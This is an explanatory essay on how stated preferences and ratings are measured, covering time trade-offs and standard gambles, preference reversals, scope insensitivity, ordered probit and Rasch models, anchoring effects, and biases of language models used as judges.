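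Even a single method can give different numbers for the same health state when the时间 period changes. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the British public about three states of osteoarthritis, using either 10 years or the person's own remaining life expectancy. Eighty people took part in the first phase and 101 in the second. Utilities tended to be lower with life expectancy. If each year were worth the same, the length of the period would not matter in a time trade-off. It should not matter in a standard gamble either, because the illness and full health last equally long.

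### Certainty, losses and the ends of the line

The standard gamble is vulnerable to the certainty effect, the extra appeal of an outcome that is guaranteed. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the best-known demonstration in 1979. They found that 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

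u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000),

and the second requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), which is the same as 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000). No utility function allows both. The same people answered both questions, so at least 45% of them must have violated expected utility, specifically the independence axiom.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains such choices by supposing that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It also says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. A patient facing the standard gamble might take life with the illness as the reference point, so that death is a loss and full health a gain. If losses count double, a patient who is indifferent at p = 0.8 has a utility for the illness of only

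0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.67.

Loss aversion should raise utilities from time trade-offs as well as from the gamble, because people resist giving up years of life. Probability weighting affects only the gamble, and valuing some years more than others affects only the trade-off. The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that these biases explain why the two methods give different utilities.

Lipman and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the biases separately. Students chose between imaginary medicines with different chances of lengthening or shortening life. The typical student counted a loss of years twice as heavily as an equal gain. The researchers then corrected each student's utilities using that student's measurements. They also tried a simpler correction, which assumed that everyone's probability weights and values for years followed standard formulas.

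| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Gap | Gap after correction with individual measurements | Gap after correction with standard formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| Worst | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.092 |

The first correction closed between 70% and 86% of each gap, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This is fairly strong evidence for Bleichrodt's explanation, because the researchers did not choose the corrections to make the methods agree. But the standard formulas widened two of the three gaps, so the result depends on exactly how one describes the biases. It also depends on the assumption that the students took life with the illness as their reference point. Earlier research found that some people in standard gambles start from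 full health instead.

The corrected numbers are also surprisingly low. The mildest state, which involves slight problems in walking and daily activities but no pain, has a utility of 0.876 in the official Dutch figures. The students' time trade-offs put it at 0.665, and correction lowered that to 0.492, which makes living in that state about as bad as losing half of one's remaining life. Young, healthy students may be poor judges of such a state. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, have since applied a similar method to 150 members of the general public.

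Visual analogue scales avoid these problems with risk and loss, but they may suffer from end-of-scale avoidance, many people's reluctance to mark the very ends of a line. Someone who would accept at most a 2% risk of death to cure a mild allergy gives it a utility of 0.98 on a standard gamble, but might mark it at 90 out of 100 on the line. This reluctance would lower scores for mild states and raise them for severe ones, so it could explain low scores for mild conditions but not low scores across the whole scale. The thyroid study instead attributes the difference between the methods to the gamble, because people dislike risk and overestimate small probabilities.

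### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Two methods can give different answers even about which outcome is better. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

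The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they looked at the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and random error could not account for the pattern. The students also rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Their choices of safer bets averaged 3.10 when they later reversed them and 3.06 when they did not, so the reversals did not come from indifference.

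Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little. Sellers priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value, but safer bets 7 cents below theirs. A second experiment, on 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more people offered a higher price for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices.

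People in that experiment named buying prices, and they reversed less often, even though expected utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices and none with selling prices. The theory permits them with buying prices because paying for a bet changes how much a person can win or lose.

In earlier work, the same researchers found that ratings of how attractive a bet is depend mainly on its probabilities, as choices do, so the problem is not with numbers in general. Pricing a bet in dollars seems to draw attention to the dollar amounts in it.

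The effect persisted with real money. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel after long instructions. Six reversed every time they could, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who had chosen a safer bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and have no bet, and the experimenter could repeat the process. Of the 11 students questioned about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trick, and two refused to change anything.

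Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which suggests that the effect is not peculiar to students. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect did not matter for economics. They designed experiments to rule out a long list of explanations, including poor incentives in the psychologists' studies, but the reversals persisted even when participants had money at stake.

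### The price of 2,000 birds and of 200,000

If willingness to pay measures value, people should pay more to prevent a larger harm. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested this at two shopping malls in Georgia. They described wire nets that would keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil, and asked people how much they would pay for the nets. Three groups of about 400 people each read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

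Economists call this scope insensitivity. Exxon hired the researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the government to use contingent valuation to set damages. The researchers say the company did not influence their work. They excluded 29% of the answers, including protests and extreme amounts, but reached the same conclusion under other exclusion rules.

Some insensitivity is reasonable. The second 100,000 birds may matter less to people than the first, and household budgets are limited. Test results also vary. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, cites more than 30 tests that compare separate groups. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered significantly more to protect a larger set of species, but people who valued both sets did not. One might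 expect the reverse, since only the people who saw both sets could compare them.

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collected 13 explanations for this insensitivity. For example, people may doubt that the larger programme would work, or treat any payment as buying the satisfaction of having helped. In their own survey on oil spills in Arctic Norway, respondents would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, the only significant difference among four sizes of spill. Sensitivity improved when the researchers accounted for how likely respondents thought the programme was to work, and when they excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions. Such exclusions can remove people who misunderstood the survey, but they carry the danger Michell saw in discarding test items that fit badly.

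A better test is how much payments rise, not just whether the rise is statistically significant. The scope elasticity is the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1% change in the size of the good. The average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give an elasticity of about 0.02. Chung (2025) reports much higher elasticities for remote ecosystems, 0.588 when people saw them in virtual reality and 0.576 when they watched a video. People would pay about 15 times as much for 100 times as much of the good at an elasticity of 0.588, but only a tenth more at 0.02.

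Survey answers are also subject to hypothetical bias, meaning that people offer more when they don't have to pay. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies. The ratio of stated to actual payments had a median of 1.35 but a mean of 2.60, because a few studies found very large overstatements. A later analysis of 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found that people overstated their payments by a factor of two.

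Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate what they will pay by a larger factor when the amount is larger, which distorts comparisons between amounts. Their simplest model predicts that people who offer $7.18 will pay $3.89, and that people who offer $26.55 will pay $10.24. The second offer is 3.7 times the first, but the second payment is only 2.6 times the first. A constant factor of two would do little harm to comparisons, because halving every offer would correct it.

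Surveyors can warn people about the bias beforehand (called cheap talk) or persuade them that their answers will affect a real decision. They can also ask how sure people are and discount the uncertain offers. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that all three help. For the last method, researchers must choose a cutoff for certainty, and *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* notes that several are possible. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options or accepted or refused a price than when they named an amount.

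### Distorted values or constructed ones?

One reading of this evidence is that people have stable values, which every method distorts in its own way. If so, researchers should be able to recover the values by measuring the distortions. Lipman and colleagues' correction with individual measurements largely passes that test. The students who corrected their reversals after a little persuasion also fit this reading, if they were fixing mistakes. But they may just have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

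On the other reading, people have no number in mind until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to their attention. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students explained that his view of a bet changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". Another said he used different models for choosing and pricing and saw no need to change either. If these students had no value in mind before the question, a correction can't recover one. This reading also makes the bird survey easier to explain, since people could settle on $25 as a decent contribution without considering how many birds it would save.

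Neither reading explains all the evidence. The Dutch students' average answers put the three health states in the same order under both methods, so the answers are not arbitrary. Yet 29 of the 97 students gave some state a lower utility than another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. People probably have fairly firm views about large differences and construct many of their other answers when asked. If so, corrections should work best where people already have a view. The bird survey suggests that many have none about the difference between 20,000 birds and 200,000.

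A correction that makes two methods agree may also change how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a hospital can either cure one patient in the mildest of the three states or move several patients from the worst state to the middle one. In the students' uncorrected answers, the cure is worth 1.6 times as much as moving one patient on the time trade-off, and 1.3 times as much on the standard gamble. After correction with individual measurements, the ratios are 3.1 and 3.6. If the hospital had to choose between curing one patient and moving two, the correction would change the better choice from moving two to curing one under both methods.

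## Are the steps on a rating scale equal?

People readily rate their health 4 out of 5, even if they struggle to say how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. Averaging such grades treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The grades alone can't show whether the steps are equal, because raters don't record the judgements behind their grades. Statisticians therefore model how judgements turn into grades and estimate the range of judgements each grade covers.

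### From a judgement to a grade

The most common model for this is the ordered probit. Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, traces it to biostatistics in 1957 and credits two political scientists, Richard McKelvey and William Zavoina, with bringing it to the social sciences in 1975. The model treats each judgement as a point on an unobserved continuous scale, called a latent scale. Thresholds divide the scale into bands, one for each grade. With five grades there are four thresholds, and a rater whose judgement falls between the second and third gives a 3.

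Judgements vary, and the model treats them as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If τₖ is the threshold between grade k and the next grade up, then

P(grade k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The lowest grade has no threshold below it and the highest has none above. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, μ is 0, σ is 1, and the thresholds on either side of grade 2 are at −1 and 1. The probability of a 2 is then 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

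The thresholds between categories don't have to be evenly spaced. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, estimates them from 1,160 festivalgoers' answers to a question about their mood. From lowest to highest, the six categories received 5, 10, 23, 151, 661 and 310 answers. So 0.4% of answers were in category 1, and 1.3% were in category 1 or 2. A standard normal distribution has these shares below −2.63 and −2.23, so those are the first two thresholds. The others are −1.84, −0.98 and 0.62. Category 2 is therefore 0.40 standard deviations wide, and category 5 is 1.60, four times as wide.

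The zero point and unit of the latent scale are arbitrary, so the analyst has to set two of the model's numbers by convention. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a chapter based on John Kruschke's statistics textbook, compares two ways to do this. One sets μ to 0 and σ to 1, and the other sets the lowest and highest thresholds, for example to 1.5 and 6.5 on a seven-point scale. Choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the model is right, it turns ordinal grades into an interval scale.

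### How average grades mislead

Suppose raters grade two chatbots from 1 to 5, with evenly spaced thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The steady chatbot's answers have a mean quality of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its mean grade is 4.00. The erratic chatbot's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the results for three values of the erratic chatbot's mean quality.

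| Erratic chatbot's mean quality | Its mean grade | Result of comparing it with the steady chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.79 | False alarm: equal quality, different grades |
| 4.2 | 3.94 | Inversion: higher quality, lower grade |
| 4.3 | 4.00 | Miss: higher quality, equal grades |

These errors occur because every answer above 4.5 gets a 5, however good it is. The erratic chatbot's best answers therefore can't make up for its worst.

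Uneven thresholds can reverse the order of two chatbots' mean grades even away from the top of the scale. Suppose the steady chatbot has a mean quality of 3.0 and the erratic one 3.2. With evenly spaced thresholds, their mean grades are 3.00 and 3.16, which is the right order. But if raters give a 3 to anything above 2.0 and a 4 to anything above 2.5, the mean grades become 3.82 and 3.53, and the steady chatbot wrongly ranks higher.

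In this model, uneven steps alone can't reverse the order of two chatbots. If both have the same standard deviation, the one with the higher mean is more likely to pass every threshold, so it gets the higher mean grade wherever the thresholds are. But uneven steps can still make the smaller of two improvements look like the larger one.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal ratings as interval data can produce false alarms (finding a difference that doesn't exist), misses (failing to find a real one) and inversions (getting its direction wrong). They looked up every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals, and found that all those analysing ordinal data had used methods meant for interval data. *Ordinal Models* puts the number of articles at 68. Averaging several ordinal questions did not solve the problem,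 and Liddell and Kruschke found no sure way to detect these errors while treating the ratings as interval data.

They showed that such errors can happen, but not how often. *Ordinal Models* gives an example from online film ratings where a standard t-test puts one film 0.14 standard deviations ahead of another and an ordered probit puts it 0.20 behind. The slides describe this example as cherry-picked. Film ratings may also be unusually prone to inversions, because some films get many ones and many fives.

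### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens's rule against averaging ordinal numbers has had critics for decades. The psychometrician Frederic Lord mocked it in a 1953 story about a professor whose machine sells numbers for football shirts. When first-year students complain that theirs are too low, a statistician averages those numbers and finds that a random draw would almost never give such a low mean. The professor protests that nobody can average football numbers, and the statistician answers that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

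Reviewers of medical education research often objected to the use of t-tests and similar methods on Likert data. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, Norman (2010) replied that studies since the 1930s had shown these methods to be robust, meaning that they rarely give wrong answers even when the data break their assumptions.

Both arguments are right about the numbers themselves. Lord's statistician wanted to know whether the machine had given out unusually low numbers, and the mean is a sensible way to find out. Similarly, an evaluator can use a t-test to check whether raters gave one chatbot higher grades than another. But robustness doesn't prevent the false alarm in the table above. The mean grades there do differ, at 4.00 and 3.79, so a perfectly reliable test would detect the difference, and more data would make the evaluator surer of it. The false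 alarm comes from concluding that the chatbots also differ in mean quality.

Tests based on ranks don't remove the difficulty either. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
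| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

With codes from 1 to 5, the students' mean is 3.62 and the Marines' is 2.75. But more Marines than students are always sad, so the Marines have the higher mean if we keep the first four codes and raise the code for "always" above 13.7. A rank test would also put the students ahead overall, and it would not show that the Marines are more common at both extremes.

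Schnuerch and colleagues recommend first checking for stochastic dominance. One group dominates another if its share of ratings above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other group's, and larger for at least one point. The dominant group then has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. An evaluator can check whether one chatbot dominates another by comparing their shares of answers graded 2 or more, 3 or more, and so on.

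### Reversing a happiness ranking

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that even an ordered probit can't settle which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument starts from the model's normal distribution, which is an assumption. Suppose the model fits people's answers, with latent happiness X. The same answers fit equally well if true happiness is e^(cX), for any positive c, and each threshold τ becomes e^(cτ). Everyone stays in the same order and the same category, but the mean is now

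e^(cμ + c²σ²/2),

which depends on the spread as well as the original mean. If group 1 has the higher μ and group 2 the higher σ, group 2 comes out happier whenever

c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

If the group with the higher mean μ also has the higher standard deviation σ, the function −e^(−cX) reverses the ranking when c is greater than twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances. The ranking therefore survives all such exponential functions only if the two standard deviations are exactly equal, which researchers will practically never find.

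A mild transformation may be enough for a reversal. If the erratic chatbot has a mean quality of 4.2 and the steady one 4.0, the reversal requires c to exceed 2 × 0.2/(2.25 − 0.25) = 0.2. At c = 0.2, each unit of quality counts 18% less than the unit below it. A user who cares more about avoiding terrible answers than getting brilliant ones could well value quality this way, and would be right to prefer the steady chatbot.

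Stochastic dominance doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang, because happiness also varies within categories. Two people who both answer "very happy" may differ a lot. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, if we assume nothing about this variation, ratings can almost always give the wrong direction for an effect. To test how much the variation matters, they asked people for a satisfaction category and then for their exact position within it. The two measures gave nearly the same results for age, income, unemployment and other characteristics, at least if people use the scale evenly.

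### How uneven are real scales?

Bond and Lang's critics accept that reversals are mathematically possible, but doubt that people use scales unevenly enough to produce them. Kaiser and the economist Maarten Vendrik (2023) showed that a reversal is possible only when an effect changes direction along the scale. Losing a job might, for example, make some people miserable while making a few others very satisfied. To check for this, they split the scale at each point in turn and estimated the effect on the share of people above the split. If the effect has the same direction at every split, no relabelling can reverse it. In a large German survey, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the characteristics they studied.

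The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people probably treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. He reasons that people answering a survey want researchers to understand them, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to share, and the obvious one is that the steps are equal. This argument makes equal steps plausible, but it isn't a measurement of how people use scales.

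Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure the steps between neighbouring categories. Their index of unevenness, C, is the standard deviation of those steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible on a scale of the same length. It is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step makes up the whole scale. On an 11-point scale, a C of 0.15 means the standard deviation of the steps is 45% of the average step.

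They surveyed 1,268 adults in the United Kingdom and estimated C in four ways:

- They told half the participants to treat a life satisfaction scale as linear, and compared the distribution of answers with that of the other half. C was 0.105.
- They asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and later to give it in feet and inches, then calculated the average height in each category. C was 0.111.
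- They did the same with weight, for which C was 0.151.
- They explained uneven scales to people and asked them to show their own steps with sliders. C averaged 0.105, and 42% of people said that their steps were equal.

Each method has a weakness. People may ignore an instruction to be linear, and may use a scale for height differently from one for satisfaction. But all four would have to err in the same direction to hide very uneven steps, and Kaiser and Lepinteur consider values above 0.3 unlikely. However, results from the instruction to be linear suggested that the categories were wider at the bottom, while the height ratings suggested that they were wider at the top. We therefore can't correct for the unevenness by relabelling the categories.

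Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 72 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,513 estimated effects. If any increasing relabelling is allowed, 60% of the effects can change direction. If only mild relabellings are allowed, with C no higher than 0.15, 18% can, and almost none of these were statistically significant at the 5% level originally. Effects lose significance more easily than they change direction. Of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 87% can become non-significant under some relabelling within the same limit.

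The relative sizes of effects are less reliable than their directions. Mildly uneven steps rarely change whether unemployment appears bad for people, but they make it very hard to say how bad it is compared with a loss of income. In studies that compare different people, the effect of unemployment on wellbeing averaged −2.37 times the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. If both effects are causal, income would have to rise about elevenfold to make up for unemployment. With C up to 0.15, the ratio can be anywhere from −1.32 to −3.29, so the necessary rise could be anywhere from just under fourfold to almost 27-fold.

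By the same index, the comparison of AI systems in the opening example is fragile. System A, with grades 3 and 3, and system B, with grades 1 and 4, tie at a C of only 0.17. Reversing the order of the Marines and students in the earlier table, by contrast, requires a C above 0.66, far beyond what Kaiser and Lepinteur think plausible.

AI rubrics may also have less even steps than satisfaction scales. Participants in the survey saw numbers from 0 to 10 with labels at the ends, a format that encourages people to space their answers evenly. When a rubric describes each grade in words, the steps depend on the descriptions, which need not be equally far apart.

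### Language models as raters

AI evaluators also have to account for some raters being more severe than others. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity together with the thresholds between adjacent ratings. It extends Rasch's model of test items, in which the chance of success depends on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, to ratings on a graded scale from several raters.

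Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence against it. If pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses category k, and pₖ₋₁ the probability of the category just below, the model is

log(pₖ/pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

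The terms on the right are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ, the difficulty of the question. Raters need a more hateful comment to agree that it calls for genocide than to agree that it is insulting.
- α, the severity of the rater. A severe rater is slower to call a comment hateful.
- τₖ, the threshold for category k. The spacing of the thresholds is free to vary.

All four terms are in units of log-odds. A rater whose severity is 0.69 higher than another's has half the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories. Because the terms add, one can subtract each rater's severity and compare comments that different people rated.

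Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. They fitted one scale to the models' answers and another to people's. The two scales put the comments in similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The gaps between the questions on respect, insult and attack were also similar, but those between dehumanization, violence and genocide were much wider on the models' scale. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal.

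The thresholds were in the right order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. The questions on insult and status each had one pair out of order, and those on dehumanization, violence and genocide showed no overall order. An ordered probit can't produce disordered thresholds, because its thresholds are cuts along a single line. In the Rasch model, the threshold τₖ reflects the choice between category k and the one below. Thresholds get out of order if, for example, raters jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and rarely use the categories in between. Averaging codes of 1 to 5 then treats steps that raters hardly use as meaningful.

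Human raters' thresholds for genocide were also faulty, which is why the collection's five genocide categories had already been merged into two. Measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem. The nine models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement) even though their thresholds were out of order.

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. An average score from a model therefore doesn't mean the same as an equal average from people. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52. Replacing a model with a more capable one could therefore make the same comments look less hateful.

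Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined a many-facet Rasch model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, their corrected ranking of AI systems ordered about one pair in ten differently from a simple ranking. Much of the correction was for biases in comparisons, such as a judge's preference for systems from its own developer, so we can't tell from this result how much uneven steps matter.

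### What the models assume in return

These models replace the assumption of equal steps with other assumptions, including one about the shape of the latent distribution. The festivalgoers' category 5 is four times as wide as category 2 only if mood is normally distributed. If moods were spread evenly over the latent scale, each category's width would be proportional to its share of the answers, and category 5 would be 66 times as wide. We can't tell from a single group's data which shape is right, because either can fit perfectly with suitable thresholds.

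Comparing several groups of ratings can partly test whether the steps are equal, if the groups share the same thresholds. *Which movie is rated better* (2017) fitted an ordered probit to the star ratings of 30 films, with one set of thresholds for all of them. This model described the ratings much better than one that treated stars as equal steps. But a reader of the post objected that sharing thresholds assumes raters are calibrated, which they would not be if fans of one kind of film gave five stars more freely than fans of another.

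The many-facet Rasch model allows for lenient and severe raters, but it assumes that each rater is equally severe about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this assumption with nine models as raters, letting each model's severity vary between questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, severity differed significantly from the model's overall level. Severity also varied with the group a comment attacked, and all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Subtracting one number for each rater would leave these differences in the scores.

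Both models also put every item on a single line. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that when tasks are diverse, one number only approximates a system's ability. An answer can be accurate but rude, and two raters who weigh accuracy and politeness differently may disagree about its place on the line even if they are equally severe.

Ratings alone still cannot show that equal distances on a fitted scale matter equally to people. Kaiser and the economist Andrew Oswald looked for other evidence in what people did after rating their satisfaction with their jobs, homes, relationships and health. In data from the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, each one-point drop in satisfaction raised the chance that people would later change jobs, move, divorce or go to hospital by a roughly constant amount. This supports equal steps if equal losses of satisfaction add equally to the chance of these events.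 That is also an assumption, but it concerns people's behaviour rather than the shape of a distribution.

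## How far do anchors and context decide the number?

Threshold models usually give each rater a fixed set of thresholds. This implies that a rater will, on average, grade an answer the same way after three very bad answers as after three very good ones. Psychologists have collected evidence for decades that earlier items do shift ratings, and recent experiments have found similar effects in LLM judges.

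### Prices from a social security number

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

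Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them, or from one they come up with themselves, and adjust too little. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

Few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but one might expect them to know what a bottle of wine is worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random device chose which of the two answers would count, and students could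 end up buying a product, so they had a reason to answer honestly. These are some of the average offers:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high digits offered more than twice as much for an average wine as students with low digits offered for a rare one. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

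Both groups of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball, but the difference was $7.45 for those with the lowest digits and $29.46 for those with the highest. The ratio of the two prices changed much less, from 1.9 to 2.1. That stability is useful for dollars, which have a natural zero, but a rating from 1 to 5 has no natural zero, so ratios between ratings mean nothing.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single value. Suppose someone might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. An offer of $25 falls inside both ranges, so the person could reasonably accept or refuse. But once they accept it for the average wine, they have to value the rare one at more than $25. Their later prices are consistent because they remember the first decision. A rater whose grades are perfectly consistent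 may likewise have chosen the first one almost arbitrarily.

Anchors still affect people who know exactly what they are pricing. In another experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then set the payment they needed to hear more screams, which they really heard if the computer offered enough. On average, they asked for 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one, and 44 cents if they had seen no anchor.

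### Which anchors work?

Replications have supported anchoring in factual estimates more consistently than anchoring in prices. The large Many Labs project repeated the classic factual questions with 36 groups and found stronger effects than the original studies. But *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak anchoring in prices for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A Swedish replication found significant effects for five of six products, while *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is…* (2020) reports no effect of a random anchor. *Not all anchors are created equal* (Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo) reports that anchors work only when people see them as a plausible price for the product.

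Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the results differ. Their new experiments varied where the anchor came from, who took part and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory. They found strong effects, near the middle of the range earlier studies had found, and none of these differences explained the disagreement. The effect did depend on whether the anchors were prices that people would plausibly pay. For example, an anchor of $2 or $900 has little influence on what people will pay for a keyboard if nobody would consider either amount.

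*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished studies. Random numbers had smaller effects or none, so the wheel-of-fortune experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a meaningless number. Anchoring is still a concern for evaluators, because the numbers raters see, such as a colleague's score or the score on a graded example, usually look relevant and fall inside the plausible range.

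### An earlier score in the judge's prompt

LLM judges often see earlier scores too, for instance when a system keeps revising an answer until the judge accepts it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and had received a certain score before. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

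Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. The differences between judges followed no clear pattern by model size. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

This may differ from the anchoring seen with the wheel of fortune. In the cases the researchers examined most closely, the note lowered scores, but which failing score it contained made comparatively little difference. Perhaps the judges treated any failing score as a sign that somebody had already judged the text poor. That would be sensible if the score were real, and Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual judgements are noisy. But evaluators usually want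 each score to be independent evidence. In the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried these instructions, neither telling the judge to disregard the note nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the total effect on scores.

### Rating an item by its neighbours

Raters don't need to see a number for context to affect them, because other items can do the same work. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people judge an item by its position among the items they have in mind. His range-frequency theory combines two kinds of position:

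J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J is the judgement, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. R is the item's place in the range, its distance from the lowest item divided by the distance between the lowest and highest. F is its place in the order, the share of the other items that fall below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 40 and w is 0.5. A five-point rating is then 1 + 4J, and it depends on the other answers:

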